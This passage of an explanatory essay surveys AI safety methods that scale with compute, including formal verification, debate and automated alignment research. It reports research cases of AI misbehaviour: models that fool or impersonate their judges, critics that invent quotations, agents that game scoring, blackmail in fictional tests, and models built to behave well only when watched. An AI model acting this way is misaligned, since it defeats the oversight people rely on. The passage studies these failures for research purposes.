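Bigger networks can still undo such gains. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 image tasks for six networks trained to be provably robust. It failed to finish 2,994 of them within 1,000 seconds. In one pair of networks, widening raised ordinary accuracy from 83.5% to 85.4%, but it also raised the share of unfinished tasks from 6.6% to 14.3% and lowered the share of images with a correct and provably stable label from 66.0% to 60.3%. The other two pairs showed a smaller increase in unfinished tasks or none.

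Language models are harder still to verify because, as *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) explains, errors in the bounds accumulate from one attention layer to the next until the guarantee is too loose to be useful. The paper's method avoids this by verifying only the final classification step of a safety filter. The proofs for the sentence classifiers in the table are similarly limited, because they don't cover the separate language model that first turns each sentence into numbers.

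Verification is harder when the verifier can only send a model inputs and read its answers. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that in the worst case such a verifier has to try every possible text, and that the number of texts grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens. Researchers can restrict the inputs to a set with a simple structure, or accept a weaker guarantee. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) takes the second approach and seeks a rigorous limit on how often rare harmful outputs occur.

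### Guaranteed safe AI

Another strategy is to check what a large model produces without verifying the model itself. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) proposed a family of approaches that combine a world model, a specification and a verifier. They argued that society already holds critical infrastructure to high safety standards and should hold equally dangerous AI systems to standards at least as high. Above some threshold of risk or capability, developers would have to provide the evidence of safety. The proposal's supporters thought that systems with such guarantees could remain competitive with those without them.

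An AI might, for example, design a controller for an electricity grid and supply a certificate that the grid stays stable. One kind of certificate is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls at every step until the system settles, much as a marble loses energy while it rolls to the bottom of a bowl. Finding such a function can be very hard, but once it is found, people only need to check that it always falls. An AI can therefore do the search without anyone having to trust it or understand how it found the function.

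One obvious objection is that somebody has to write the specification, and a mistake in it survives the proof. Another is that a valid proof about an inaccurate world model guarantees nothing about the world. The drone task in the table illustrates the second problem. It replaces the physics of flight with a small network trained to approximate it, so all 80 results are about the approximation.

David Dalrymple and Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal, went on to run Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body. The programme's plans contain their fullest answers. In *Safeguarded AI*, a programme document from May 2026, Ammann wants world models to include uncertainty, even when nobody can assign it a probability. While the system runs, a monitor would compare its observations with the model and flag anything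 that didn't fit, and a simpler backup controller could be ready to take over. A specification could limit the probability of a harmful outcome relative to what it would be if the system did nothing, so people would not have to describe a good world in full.

These answers are convincing for an electricity grid, where engineers know what a blackout is and have equations for the current. They are much less convincing for a general assistant, because limiting harm relative to doing nothing still requires a list of harms and a model of how each could occur. Ammann's examples are mostly bounded systems, such as medical devices and supply chains.

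### Where the Safeguarded AI programme stands

The programme has changed a good deal since it began in 2024. In April 2025, ARIA described the programme's aim as developing the safety standards needed for transformational AI, because current techniques couldn't be relied on. The first plan was to show that AI could be useful in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so build support for a rule that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that allows only verified actions.

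In November 2025 ARIA cancelled a competition to fund a team that would train specialised AI for the purpose. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models had improved faster than he expected, and that he now thought many of the necessary skills would "come online soon by default". The £18 million went to tools for writing, storing and checking proofs. This is a strong example of Sutton's lesson, because a programme founded on formal logic gave up its specialised AI when it expected general models to overtake it. It kept the tools, though, since a better general model makes a proof checker more useful.

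ARIA later dropped a planned round of work on physical systems and moved towards cybersecurity. It had hoped to offer a safer alternative to the general chat interface, assuming that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, but concluded that events had disproved this assumption. Ammann, who took over as director, also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. By December 2026, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme was spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help prove that production software and hardware are secure. They include work on containing AI agents and on code in millions of Android devices. The programme ends in late 2027.

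Security software is a sensible place to try this. Ammann cites an earlier American defence programme whose verified components, including a small operating-system kernel called seL4, withstood sustained attacks by hired experts, even on a crewed helicopter. Verification failed to spread mainly because the human effort it required grew quickly with the size of the system. But proving that a firewall blocks certain traffic is a much narrower goal than the original one of making powerful AI safe in general.

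### Proofs as a target for search

A proof checker gives alignment a reliable score, which it otherwise lacks. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a person or an AI writes a theorem and a proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. Checking takes little compute and needs no expert, so an AI system can attempt a proof millions of times and learn from the results, much as a Go program learns from wins and losses. A member of the Lean community (2025) made this comparison in an online discussion, and added that researchers were moving from AlphaZero-style search to language models that learn to write Lean.

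Dalrymple also argues that proof checking is less vulnerable to overoptimisation than tests or reward models are. A program can pass a set of tests by handling only the cases in them, but a proof has to hold for every case, so a trusted kernel is much harder to cheat. Unlike a reward model, a sound kernel doesn't become less reliable when a system optimises harder against it.

In 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten new results, including solutions to two problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model generated the mathematical arguments, and OpenAI helped to write the manuscripts and translate the proofs into Lean. On his blog, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that, by OpenAI's account, there had been no progress on the main results for at least ten years and each had cost less than $2,000 in computation. He added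 that OpenAI had not disclosed how many problems it had tried without success, and without that number nobody can tell how quickly more compute produces more proofs.

Some of OpenAI's earlier work lacked this kind of check. In February 2026 it published attempts at the ten research-level problems of a challenge called First Proof, and it conceded in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, treat Lean as a remedy for this unreliability, and they tested it on a large set of open problems. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported that Anthropic and Google had also announced mathematical advances, and outside readers have to take such announcements largely on trust unless the proofs come in a form that anyone can check.

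Verification software has benefited in the same way. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, wrote Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 competition. The work took two months and was directed by Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University. Vibecheck scored 2,279 points to the winner's 2,344, and the organisers rejected none of its answers in the regular contest. The same group's older program, nnenum, came eleventh with 489. This comparison somewhat overstates the AI's contribution, since nnenum attempted about half as many sets of tasks and ran without a graphics processor, and Bak has years of experience in the field. Still, a general model wrote a program that came close to the best specialist one in a field where it could test its work.

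The kernel checks whether the proof is valid, but not whether the theorem states what the developer wants. Suppose a developer asks for a sorting program and specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and the proof is very short. An AI rewarded for verified programs could easily end up writing that program. The developer can fix this by also requiring the output to contain the same items as the input, which completes the specification for sorting. In mathematics, too, experts can usually read a theorem and agree that it states the intended problem. But nobody knows how many such requirements it would take to specify "no serious harm".

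### Compact proofs

Length is a further problem for proofs about neural networks. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) asked whether understanding a network could shorten them, using small transformers trained to pick the largest of K numbers. The obvious way to prove that such a network is accurate is to run it on every possible input. If the numbers range from 0 to 63, there are about 17 million inputs when K is 4 and more than 10¹⁸ when K is 10.

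Suppose a researcher finds that the network pays most attention to the largest number and then copies whatever it attends to. The researcher can then treat attention and copying separately in a proof, comparing numbers in pairs, of which there are only 4,096, and bounding the errors that remain. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method, in which a researcher turns an explanation into a program that takes in the network's parameters and returns an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. A good explanation gives a high guaranteed accuracy with little computation.

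Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that more understanding makes proofs more efficient. They also found that the tightness of the guarantee could serve as a grade for the explanation. This could help with checking a trained explainer, because an explanation that merely sounds plausible would produce a weak guarantee, and no human or language model would have to judge the explanation.

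The method is far from practical. The networks had a single layer and lacked several standard components, and the researchers could not shorten the part of the proof about copying by much. The main obstacle is what they call compounding structureless errors. A network's calculations contain many small deviations that follow no pattern anyone can describe. To prove a guarantee, researchers have to assume that these all push in the worst direction, so the guarantee weakens as they accumulate. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens, which might scale better but would not be proofs.

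*The Sweet Lesson*, a post about AI safety and compute (unrelated to the Asterisk essay), lists this work among the approaches that could scale. The idea is to search for explanations automatically, starting with the most important parts of a model's behaviour and continuing until the compute runs out. Nobody has yet shown that this works on a large model.

### What compute cannot check

Finding proofs, certificates and verified programs is the part of formal verification that scales best. Each can be checked quickly and reliably, and human effort per result is already falling. Direct verification of existing networks also improves with compute, but exponential growth in the number of cases can cancel the gains. By the three questions asked of other methods, human knowledge enters formal verification mostly through the objective and the check, and a better search can use the same specification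 and kernel. Sutton's argument gives little reason to expect general methods to overtake proof checkers, since those methods do better when they have one.

Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proving, trust will depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to audit carefully. AI can help by drafting specifications and looking for odd cases they allow. How much it helps depends on whether the assisting model is reliable, which Ammann lists among the programme's open questions. Someone also has to decide how much risk is acceptable and whose preferences count when people disagree, and the programme includes a strand of social science work on these questions.

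## Oversight methods meant to improve with compute

People can audit a specification or judge an AI's answers only as fast as they can read and understand them. Scalable oversight is the study of how people or weaker models can supervise systems whose work they can't check directly. Researchers have designed several of these methods to improve with compute. Some safety problems may need no special method, though, because larger models solve them.

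### What scale fixes unaided

The finding in the post *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* that around half of safety benchmarks (standard tests of properties such as fairness or truthfulness) closely track general capability comes from a longer paper. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, reached it in three steps:

1. They gathered the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as exam questions and school mathematics, and put all the tests on a common scale.
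2. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of the 12 tests on which the models differ most. This single number, the capabilities score, accounted for about 71% of the variation among the models.
3. They ranked the models by capabilities score and again by each safety benchmark, with higher scores always meaning safer, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. It is 100% if the rankings are identical, 0% if they are unrelated and −100% if one reverses the other.

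They did the same with the compute used in training, which they could estimate for 21 of the models.

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| ETHICS | Recognising what people consider right | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
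| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups of people alike | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safety training | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% | −91.1% |

The tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so a developer learns little from ETHICS beyond what an ordinary exam would show. QuALITY is on the list because researchers use it in oversight experiments. But a higher score on QuALITY shows only that a model reads better, not that a weaker judge could supervise it.

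Larger models were better at recognising what people consider right, and also more inclined to agree with whatever the user thought. This fits the earlier point that a model can predict what people want without acting on it. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge may track capability while tests of behaviour do not, but they warn against trusting such distinctions without measuring. Their own results on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventures that tests whether a model seeks power, support that warning. The correlation with capability was −46.1% in one version of the paper and 46% in the version presented at the NeurIPS conference. The sizes are so similar that one version may have scored the test the wrong way round, but readers can't tell which, so they can't tell whether larger models seek more power.

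A reader of the post objected more generally that newer models are more capable but have usually also had more safety training, so a correlation doesn't show that capability made them safer. One of the researchers agreed that the correlations are not causal and might not hold for later models. He said the method makes most sense for models built with the same techniques. The conference version includes a case where post-training reversed the correlation with capability. On a test of refusing to help with cyberattacks, the correlation was −25% for models straight out of pretraining and 55% for chat models.

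More recent measurements are no clearer. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' ratings by users and their tendency to behave safely. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 and found that the result depends on how the test is scored. On a benchmark that asks models to spot unsafe behaviour in records of AI agents, balanced accuracy correlated at 0.71 with MMLU, a broad exam, but the share of harmless records that a model correctly identified correlated at only 0.16. More knowledgeable models were also more likely to blackmail or leak information in fictional scenarios (−0.44 across 21 models), though this link weakened considerably when the researchers added more models.

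*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that those for the same capability tend to rank models alike, while safety benchmarks for refusal or bias often disagree. Scale reliably improves what models know about safety, but whether it improves how they behave seems to depend on the behaviour and the training.

### Methods that turn compute into safety

Ren's group concluded that researchers should work on the problems that scale leaves unsolved. In *The Sweet Lesson*, Jesse Hoogland concluded that AI safety methods should themselves give better results with more compute, which he calls a corollary of the bitter lesson.

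Defence against jailbreaks shows the difference between scaling a model and scaling a safety method. *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?* (Gleave, 2024) reported experiments on models of 14 million to 12 billion parameters that classified text, for instance as spam or not. An attacker could add a string of characters to the end of the text to make the model misclassify it. Enlarging the model about a thousandfold cut the attacker's success rate on spam from roughly 90% to 10%, but on some other tasks size made little difference. The researchers then tried adversarial training, in which they repeatedly attacked the model and added the attacks to its training data. Each doubling of the compute used for adversarial training doubled the compute an attacker needed to achieve the same success rate.

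This is the kind of relationship Hoogland wants, but the defender has to use orders of magnitude more compute than the attacker. Larger models did have an advantage when the attacker put the string in the middle of the text instead of at the end. Adversarial training still protected them fairly well, but it helped the small models much less.

Hoogland's list of promising methods also includes debate, deliberative alignment and Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI. A reader pointed out that "scalable" in "scalable oversight" originally meant extending human supervision to systems more capable than humans. A method could do that without improving safety at a predictable rate as compute grows, though many proposals aim to do both.

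Following Geoffrey Irving, Hoogland holds that theorists should work out what an oversight method would produce given as much compute and data as it could use, perhaps under some simplifying assumptions. Experimenters should then check whether those assumptions hold in practice, for example whether training has really converged. The theory is needed because a method can improve with compute for a while and still give bad results eventually, as optimisation against a fixed reward model does.

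### How debate is supposed to work

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two equally capable AIs argue before a judge, who can be a person or a weaker model, and training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. If exposing a lie is easier than defending one, as they hoped, the AIs should learn to tell the truth.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that submits a large change to some software. A second AI claims that one function returns a wrong value for a certain input. The first traces the function step by step to defend it, and the second objects to a single step, which relies on a code library. They end up disagreeing only about which version of the library is installed, which a person can look up without understanding the rest of the code.

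The reason to expect this to work for very long arguments comes from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. Suppose an AI claims that a calculation of a million steps ends in "yes", and the judge can check only one step:

1. The first AI states what the computer's memory contained after 500,000 steps.
2. If the claim is false, there must be an error in the first half or the second half. The opponent chooses the half that contains it.
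3. They repeat this with the chosen half, then with half of that, and so on.
4. After 20 rounds a single step remains, and the judge checks it.

If the debaters argued about a calculation a thousand times as long, the judge would face only ten more rounds, so the AIs' compute can grow enormously while the human effort hardly changes. In complexity theory terms, a judge working alone can settle problems in NP, whose "yes" answers have short proofs. With ideal debaters, the same judge can settle everything in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Most theorists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

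The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so an honest one can always find the error. Real debaters can't always find it, which leads to the obfuscated arguments problem that Beth Barnes described in 2020 after it appeared in experiments. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into many difficult subclaims, one of which is false. The opponent may know there is a mistake but be unable to find it. With 100 subclaims, an opponent who guesses will pick the false one 1% of the time, so the dishonest debater nearly always wins.

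One way out is to make debaters write out a complete argument that a person could check line by line. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this a large sacrifice, since the original game lets debaters go straight to the disputed point. Their own protocol, prover–estimator debate, keeps that advantage and changes who has to find the flaw:

1. The prover breaks the claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
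3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and they debate that subclaim in the same way.
4. If the prover can't identify a probability that is wrong, the estimator wins.

In the example with 100 subclaims, the estimator can give each one a 99% probability of being true. The prover doesn't know which one is false either, so it has no reliable way to show that any of the probabilities is wrong. An argument that needs all 100 steps to hold doesn't establish much if each has a 1% chance of failing. If the failures were independent, it would hold only about 37% of the time.

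An honest prover with an equally delicate argument would lose for the same reason. The protocol therefore works only if the prover can find a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't change when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. For the software, that might mean enough tests to show that the code probably works even if a few are unreliable. When no such argument exists, the protocol rejects the claim, true or not. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation because it makes the method less useful but not less safe. They also think people should distrust any conclusion that depends on many uncertain judgements being exactly right.

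They proved that an honest prover with a stable argument wins, and that an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover with comparable compute. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because it defined stability badly. Three of the researchers found and corrected the error.

In these proofs the human judge is an oracle, a black box that the protocol can consult for the correct answer to a narrow question. Complexity theory supplies the structure of debate, but whether people behave like oracles is a question for psychology. If people make systematic mistakes, a dishonest debater could steer the argument towards questions they get wrong, and more compute would make it better at doing so.

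### Experiments with human judges

In early experiments with people in 2022, short debates did not help judges answer questions about a text they had too little time to read. Later studies found that debate helped when the debaters had a text the judge could not see, but results were mixed when the judge had the same information as the debaters.

Two more recent studies measured what people believed before and after a debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged factual claims about it. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), the topics were little-known scientific and technological developments, and about half of the judges, by design, started with the wrong general belief. Both studies compared debate with consultancy, in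 which a single AI argues for one answer whether or not that answer is right. Consultancy stands in for ordinary training on human feedback, where no one argues against the AI's answer.

| Study | Help the judges received | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | Consultant who disagreed with the judge | 62.8% | 58.7% |
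| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate, then a weighted vote among judges | 45.8% | 65.3% |

People's judgments improved after a debate, while advice from a single adviser either didn't help or made them worse. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also cites earlier experiments with language models, in which judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result. One-sided advice therefore becomes more dangerous as advisers become more capable, which is a good reason to have an opponent argue the other side.

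The improvement is smaller than it looks, though. Carro's judges chose between two statements, so guessing would give 50% accuracy, and judges who had just read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 reached 57.6%. On a related question, which tested whether judges could apply what they had learned, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but with this many participants the difference could easily be due to chance.

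Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, looked for systematic mistakes directly. They had language models debate who committed the crime in four detective stories with known solutions. They then rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a known weakness in human judgement, using jargon, logical fallacies, unnecessary length or people's attachment to the first information they hear. Each of 369 people read one debate and named the culprit. The changes moved verdicts towards the manipulated side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right. The study was too small to show which of the four changes worked.

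This experiment probably makes debate look worse than it is. The researchers kept only manipulated debates that had already changed the verdict of at least one language model. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent couldn't point out a fallacy or explain the jargon, as a trained opponent would have every reason to do. But the result shows that people don't behave like oracles, and that the rules of a debate must account for human error. Some of the remedies come from psychology too. The weighted vote in the table draws on research into the wisdom of crowds, and it gave the highest accuracy of any arrangement Carro's group tried with people.

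Model judges gained less from debate than people did. When Carro's group gave the models no prior belief about the topic, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Claude Sonnet 4 from 85.3% to 79.0%. No method of combining several model judges significantly improved their accuracy. If only people benefit from debate, developers can't cut costs by replacing human judges with compute.

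*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) studied four oversight games. In one of them, debate, more able overseers did better, but more able deceivers did not. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that debate was the most successful of the four when the gap in ability was fixed, but that success in all four fell as the overseen system grew stronger.

### Training by debate

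In all of these experiments the debaters' behaviour was fixed in advance, but the 2018 proposal was to train AIs by debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class this way at Google DeepMind, using a smaller, weaker judge that did not learn. The task was competition mathematics, so the researchers could check the answers, but they did not use the correct answers in training.

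In the comparison condition, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether it was right. In the debate condition, the same model also played a critic who saw the solution and argued against it. If the judge gave the solver a reward of r, the critic received 1 − r.

Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, and its reward rose while its accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic. With a critic, the judge remained about as good at recognising correct solutions, and accuracy stayed near its peak. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the last two.

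Two points of accuracy is a modest gain. It matters more that further training no longer hurt accuracy, since a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop. But accuracy did not improve steadily with extra compute. It levelled off after about 40% of the training, and debate needed more training than the baseline to reach its peak. Adding a third turn, in which the solver answered the critic, helped only when the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fifty words. With that judge, the critic often bluffed and even invented quotations from the solution, and the solver replied in capital letters.

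The experiment also depended on a hand-written rule. In early runs, the critic's replies grew longer, and it won nearly every debate because the judge favoured long answers. The researchers then limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words and penalised longer ones. They think debaters will probably learn to fool the judge without such restrictions. The limit builds in knowledge of a particular judge's weakness, and it has the drawback Sutton would expect, since a critic can't explain a subtle error in 100 words. Kenton and colleagues hope that better protocols or stronger judges will make the limit unnecessary.

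The evidence from other groups is mixed. In a similar experiment on easier problems, Wells and colleagues found that debate made solutions more accurate, but that the critic increasingly exploited the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that debate without further training helps only if the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Mathematics also has definite answers, and nobody knows whether debate would work as well for judging the quality of a policy proposal or the honesty of a research summary, where it is harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one.

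### Longer reasoning and better estimates of risk

Debate uses extra compute to help a judge, while OpenAI's deliberative alignment uses it to help the model judge its own conduct. Developers train the model on a written safety specification and teach it to reason about the relevant parts before it answers. With more compute at that point, the model can reason for longer and has more opportunity to notice that a request is dangerous or that two rules conflict.

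Hoogland asks whether a model trained this way learns the specification or only simple rules of thumb, such as refusing whenever a prompt mentions a weapon. Longer reasoning should lead to better decisions if the model has learned the specification, but may add little if it has learned only rules of thumb. The model may also reason its way to an excuse, as Qwen2.5 did with its safety policy and Claude Mythos 5 did with its talk of a simulation. Longer reasoning helps only if the model has already learned to use it honestly, and experiments with more reasoning can't by themselves show whether it has.

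Yoshua Bengio proposes a separate system, called Scientist AI, that would estimate danger without pursuing goals in the world. It would weight many possible explanations of the available evidence by their probability and use them to estimate the probability that another AI's action leads to catastrophe. That AI could act only if the estimate was low enough.

Suppose there are two theories about a new chemical process. One has a 90% probability and implies a 1% chance of disaster, and the other has a 10% probability and implies a 40% chance. The correct estimate of the risk is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 40%, or 4.9%. In practice there would be too many theories to list, so the system would sample some of them according to their probability. If it sampled five, it would have a 59% chance of missing the dangerous theory and reporting a risk of 1%. With 50 samples, that chance would fall to about 0.5%.

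Extra compute therefore improves the approximation, and Bengio and his co-authors claim that "with more and more compute, it converges to the correct prediction". If so, the procedure approaches a good result as compute grows, unlike optimisation against a reward model. But Hoogland lists as an open question whether generative flow networks, the training method Bengio has in mind, provably converge. These networks learn to produce candidates in proportion to a score, here the probability of a theory. The prediction in the limit is also correct only relative to the theories the system can express and the definition of catastrophe that people write for it. Bengio expects the procedure's cost to be competitive with that of running the AI it guards. If it were much higher, companies would be tempted to take fewer samples.

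### Alignment during large-scale reinforcement learning

Even a good oversight method may fail if developers apply it too late. *High-Compute Alignment & Control* (Brown, 2025) presents Stephen McAleer's argument that alignment has to happen during the most compute-intensive part of reinforcement learning. McAleer thinks that a little alignment training at the end no longer works for reasoning models, because large-scale reinforcement learning makes them more capable, more focused on goals and harder to align.

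Brown disagreed with part of this diagnosis during the talk. He accepts that more capable models make alignment much harder, but he thinks large-scale reinforcement learning amplifies familiar problems such as reward hacking rather than creating a fundamentally different one. If he is right, lessons about overoptimisation in smaller models should carry over. McAleer's view implies that some failures will appear only at a scale that few outside the largest companies can afford to study. He proposes to examine this with "model organisms", models deliberately made misaligned. Studying them could show whether misalignment comes from exploiting the reward or from practice at long, goal-directed tasks.

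McAleer's main proposal is adversarial training of a grader. One model tries to cheat without being detected, and the grader learns to catch it. To correct the grader, the researchers need tasks where they know whether cheating took place. They then use the grader to reward other models throughout reinforcement learning. For tasks where nobody knows the truth, he would rely on scalable oversight methods such as debate.

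McAleer and Brown also disagree about whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, and the experiment by Kenton and colleagues gives each of them some support. The weak judge alone soon began to reward wrong answers, as McAleer would expect. It stayed accurate for much longer when it had a critic as able as the solver, so Brown may be right that checking is easier than doing, provided the checker has help. Weak-to-strong supervision, which trains a stronger model directly on a weaker one's labels, provides no such help. In another run, Kenton and colleagues instructed the solver to give wrong answers, and training by debate overcame the instruction. They call this a mild test. A harder test would use a model that had learned to behave well only when it was being watched, and nobody has yet trained such a model by debate.

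Brown points out that McAleer's grader learns from tasks with known answers, so developers would have to trust that it works equally well on tasks without them. Gleave's experiments suggest that this kind of transfer is partial and that larger models are better at it, but his models only had to recognise a familiar attack in a different position. A grader that had learned to spot cheating in programming tasks would have to recognise it in medical advice or political analysis, where developers couldn't easily tell when it failed.

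## Automated alignment research and the useful life of hand-built methods

In the methods described so far, a person had the idea and compute made it work better. Irving and his co-authors took debate from complexity theory, and the team at AE Studio took self-other overlap from neuroscience. AI agents can now try to find methods too. When they propose alignment methods, test them and keep the best, they are carrying out a search, one of the two methods that Sutton says scale without limit. The bitter lesson would then also apply to the researchers' work of finding methods. Even a borrowed idea that improves with compute might do worse than one that agents found.

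### Weak-to-strong supervision and the April study

In weak-to-strong supervision, a weak model labels training examples and a strong model learns from the labels. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong one for a future AI whose work they can't fully judge. The strong model might learn to repeat the mistakes in the labels. But it may already be able to do the task after pretraining, and imperfect labels could then be enough to bring out that ability.

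Researchers measure success by the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The student is the strong model after training on the weak model's labels, and the ceiling is the same model after training on correct labels. If the teacher gets 60% of questions right and the ceiling is 80%, a student that reaches 65% scores 0.25, because it has recovered a quarter of the gap. A score of 0 means that the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means that it matches the ceiling. Calculating the score requires correct answers, which people won't have when they supervise an AI that knows more than they do.

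In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The student had 4 billion parameters and the teacher 0.5 billion, and the main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Each agent could run experiments, read the others' findings on a shared forum, and send predictions to a server that returned a score. Two of the researchers had first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the best of these recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000.

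The comparison is biased in the agents' favour, because the two researchers put in far fewer hours and tuned existing methods instead of inventing new ones. The agents could also submit as many predictions as they liked, so some of their gain may come from choosing whatever happened to do well on that test. They also gamed the scoring in ways none of the researchers had predicted.

Results on other tasks are therefore more informative. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the agents' best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, about double the human result. Their second-best recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made programming worse. When Anthropic tried one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, the improvement was 0.5 points, within the noise. The summary calls this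 idea the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78, so the best method may never have been tested at that scale. They suspect they failed to get a strong enough signal from the larger model, and they say the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work with.

The study also tested how much guidance the agents needed. Each began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. Without these suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and recovered much less of the gap, though still almost three times as much as the researchers had. When Wen's team prescribed a detailed workflow, the agents did worse because they rushed into full experiments instead of trying small ones first. Sutton would expect the prescribed workflow to fail, but the vague suggestions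 were also human knowledge, and they helped. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 454* that the real question is when machines can propose good research directions themselves, since this would remove the only meaningful part people had played.

### Ten alignment failures

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, put that question to a more varied test. They chose ten known ways for a model to misbehave, and for each one they picked a small open model, of 2 to 7 billion parameters, that did so. The search went as follows:

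1. Four AI agents surveyed published work on the failure.
2. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 each proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. An AI monitor read the code and rejected any method that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.
4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. A separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks and posted it to a shared leaderboard, and the agents tried again, for up to 48 hours.

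The score for each benchmark is the share of the gap to a perfect result that training closes, so a model that rises from 0.5 to 0.8 scores 60%. The overall score is the geometric mean of the benchmark scores. Scores of 80%, 40% and 10% give about 32%, compared with 43% for an ordinary average. A zero on any benchmark makes the overall score zero, so an agent can't win by improving on a single test. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that significantly lowered a model's scores on mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

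| Failure | Gap closed by the best method | Size of the larger model in the second test |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | 2× |
| Deception | 82% | 4.5× |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 79% | 2× |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | 1.8× |
| Social bias | 60% | 2× |
| Privacy violation | 57% | 3.7× |
| Power seeking | 41% | 4.7× |
| Hallucination | 40% | 2.7× |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | 2× |
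| Sycophancy | 26% | 2× |

For each failure, the researchers withheld one benchmark from the agents. The leading method beat the untrained model on all ten withheld benchmarks, and the gains carried over to the larger models in the last column. The researchers also used Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor invents new scenarios and tries to provoke the bad behaviour over several turns of conversation. The trained models did better on almost every audit.

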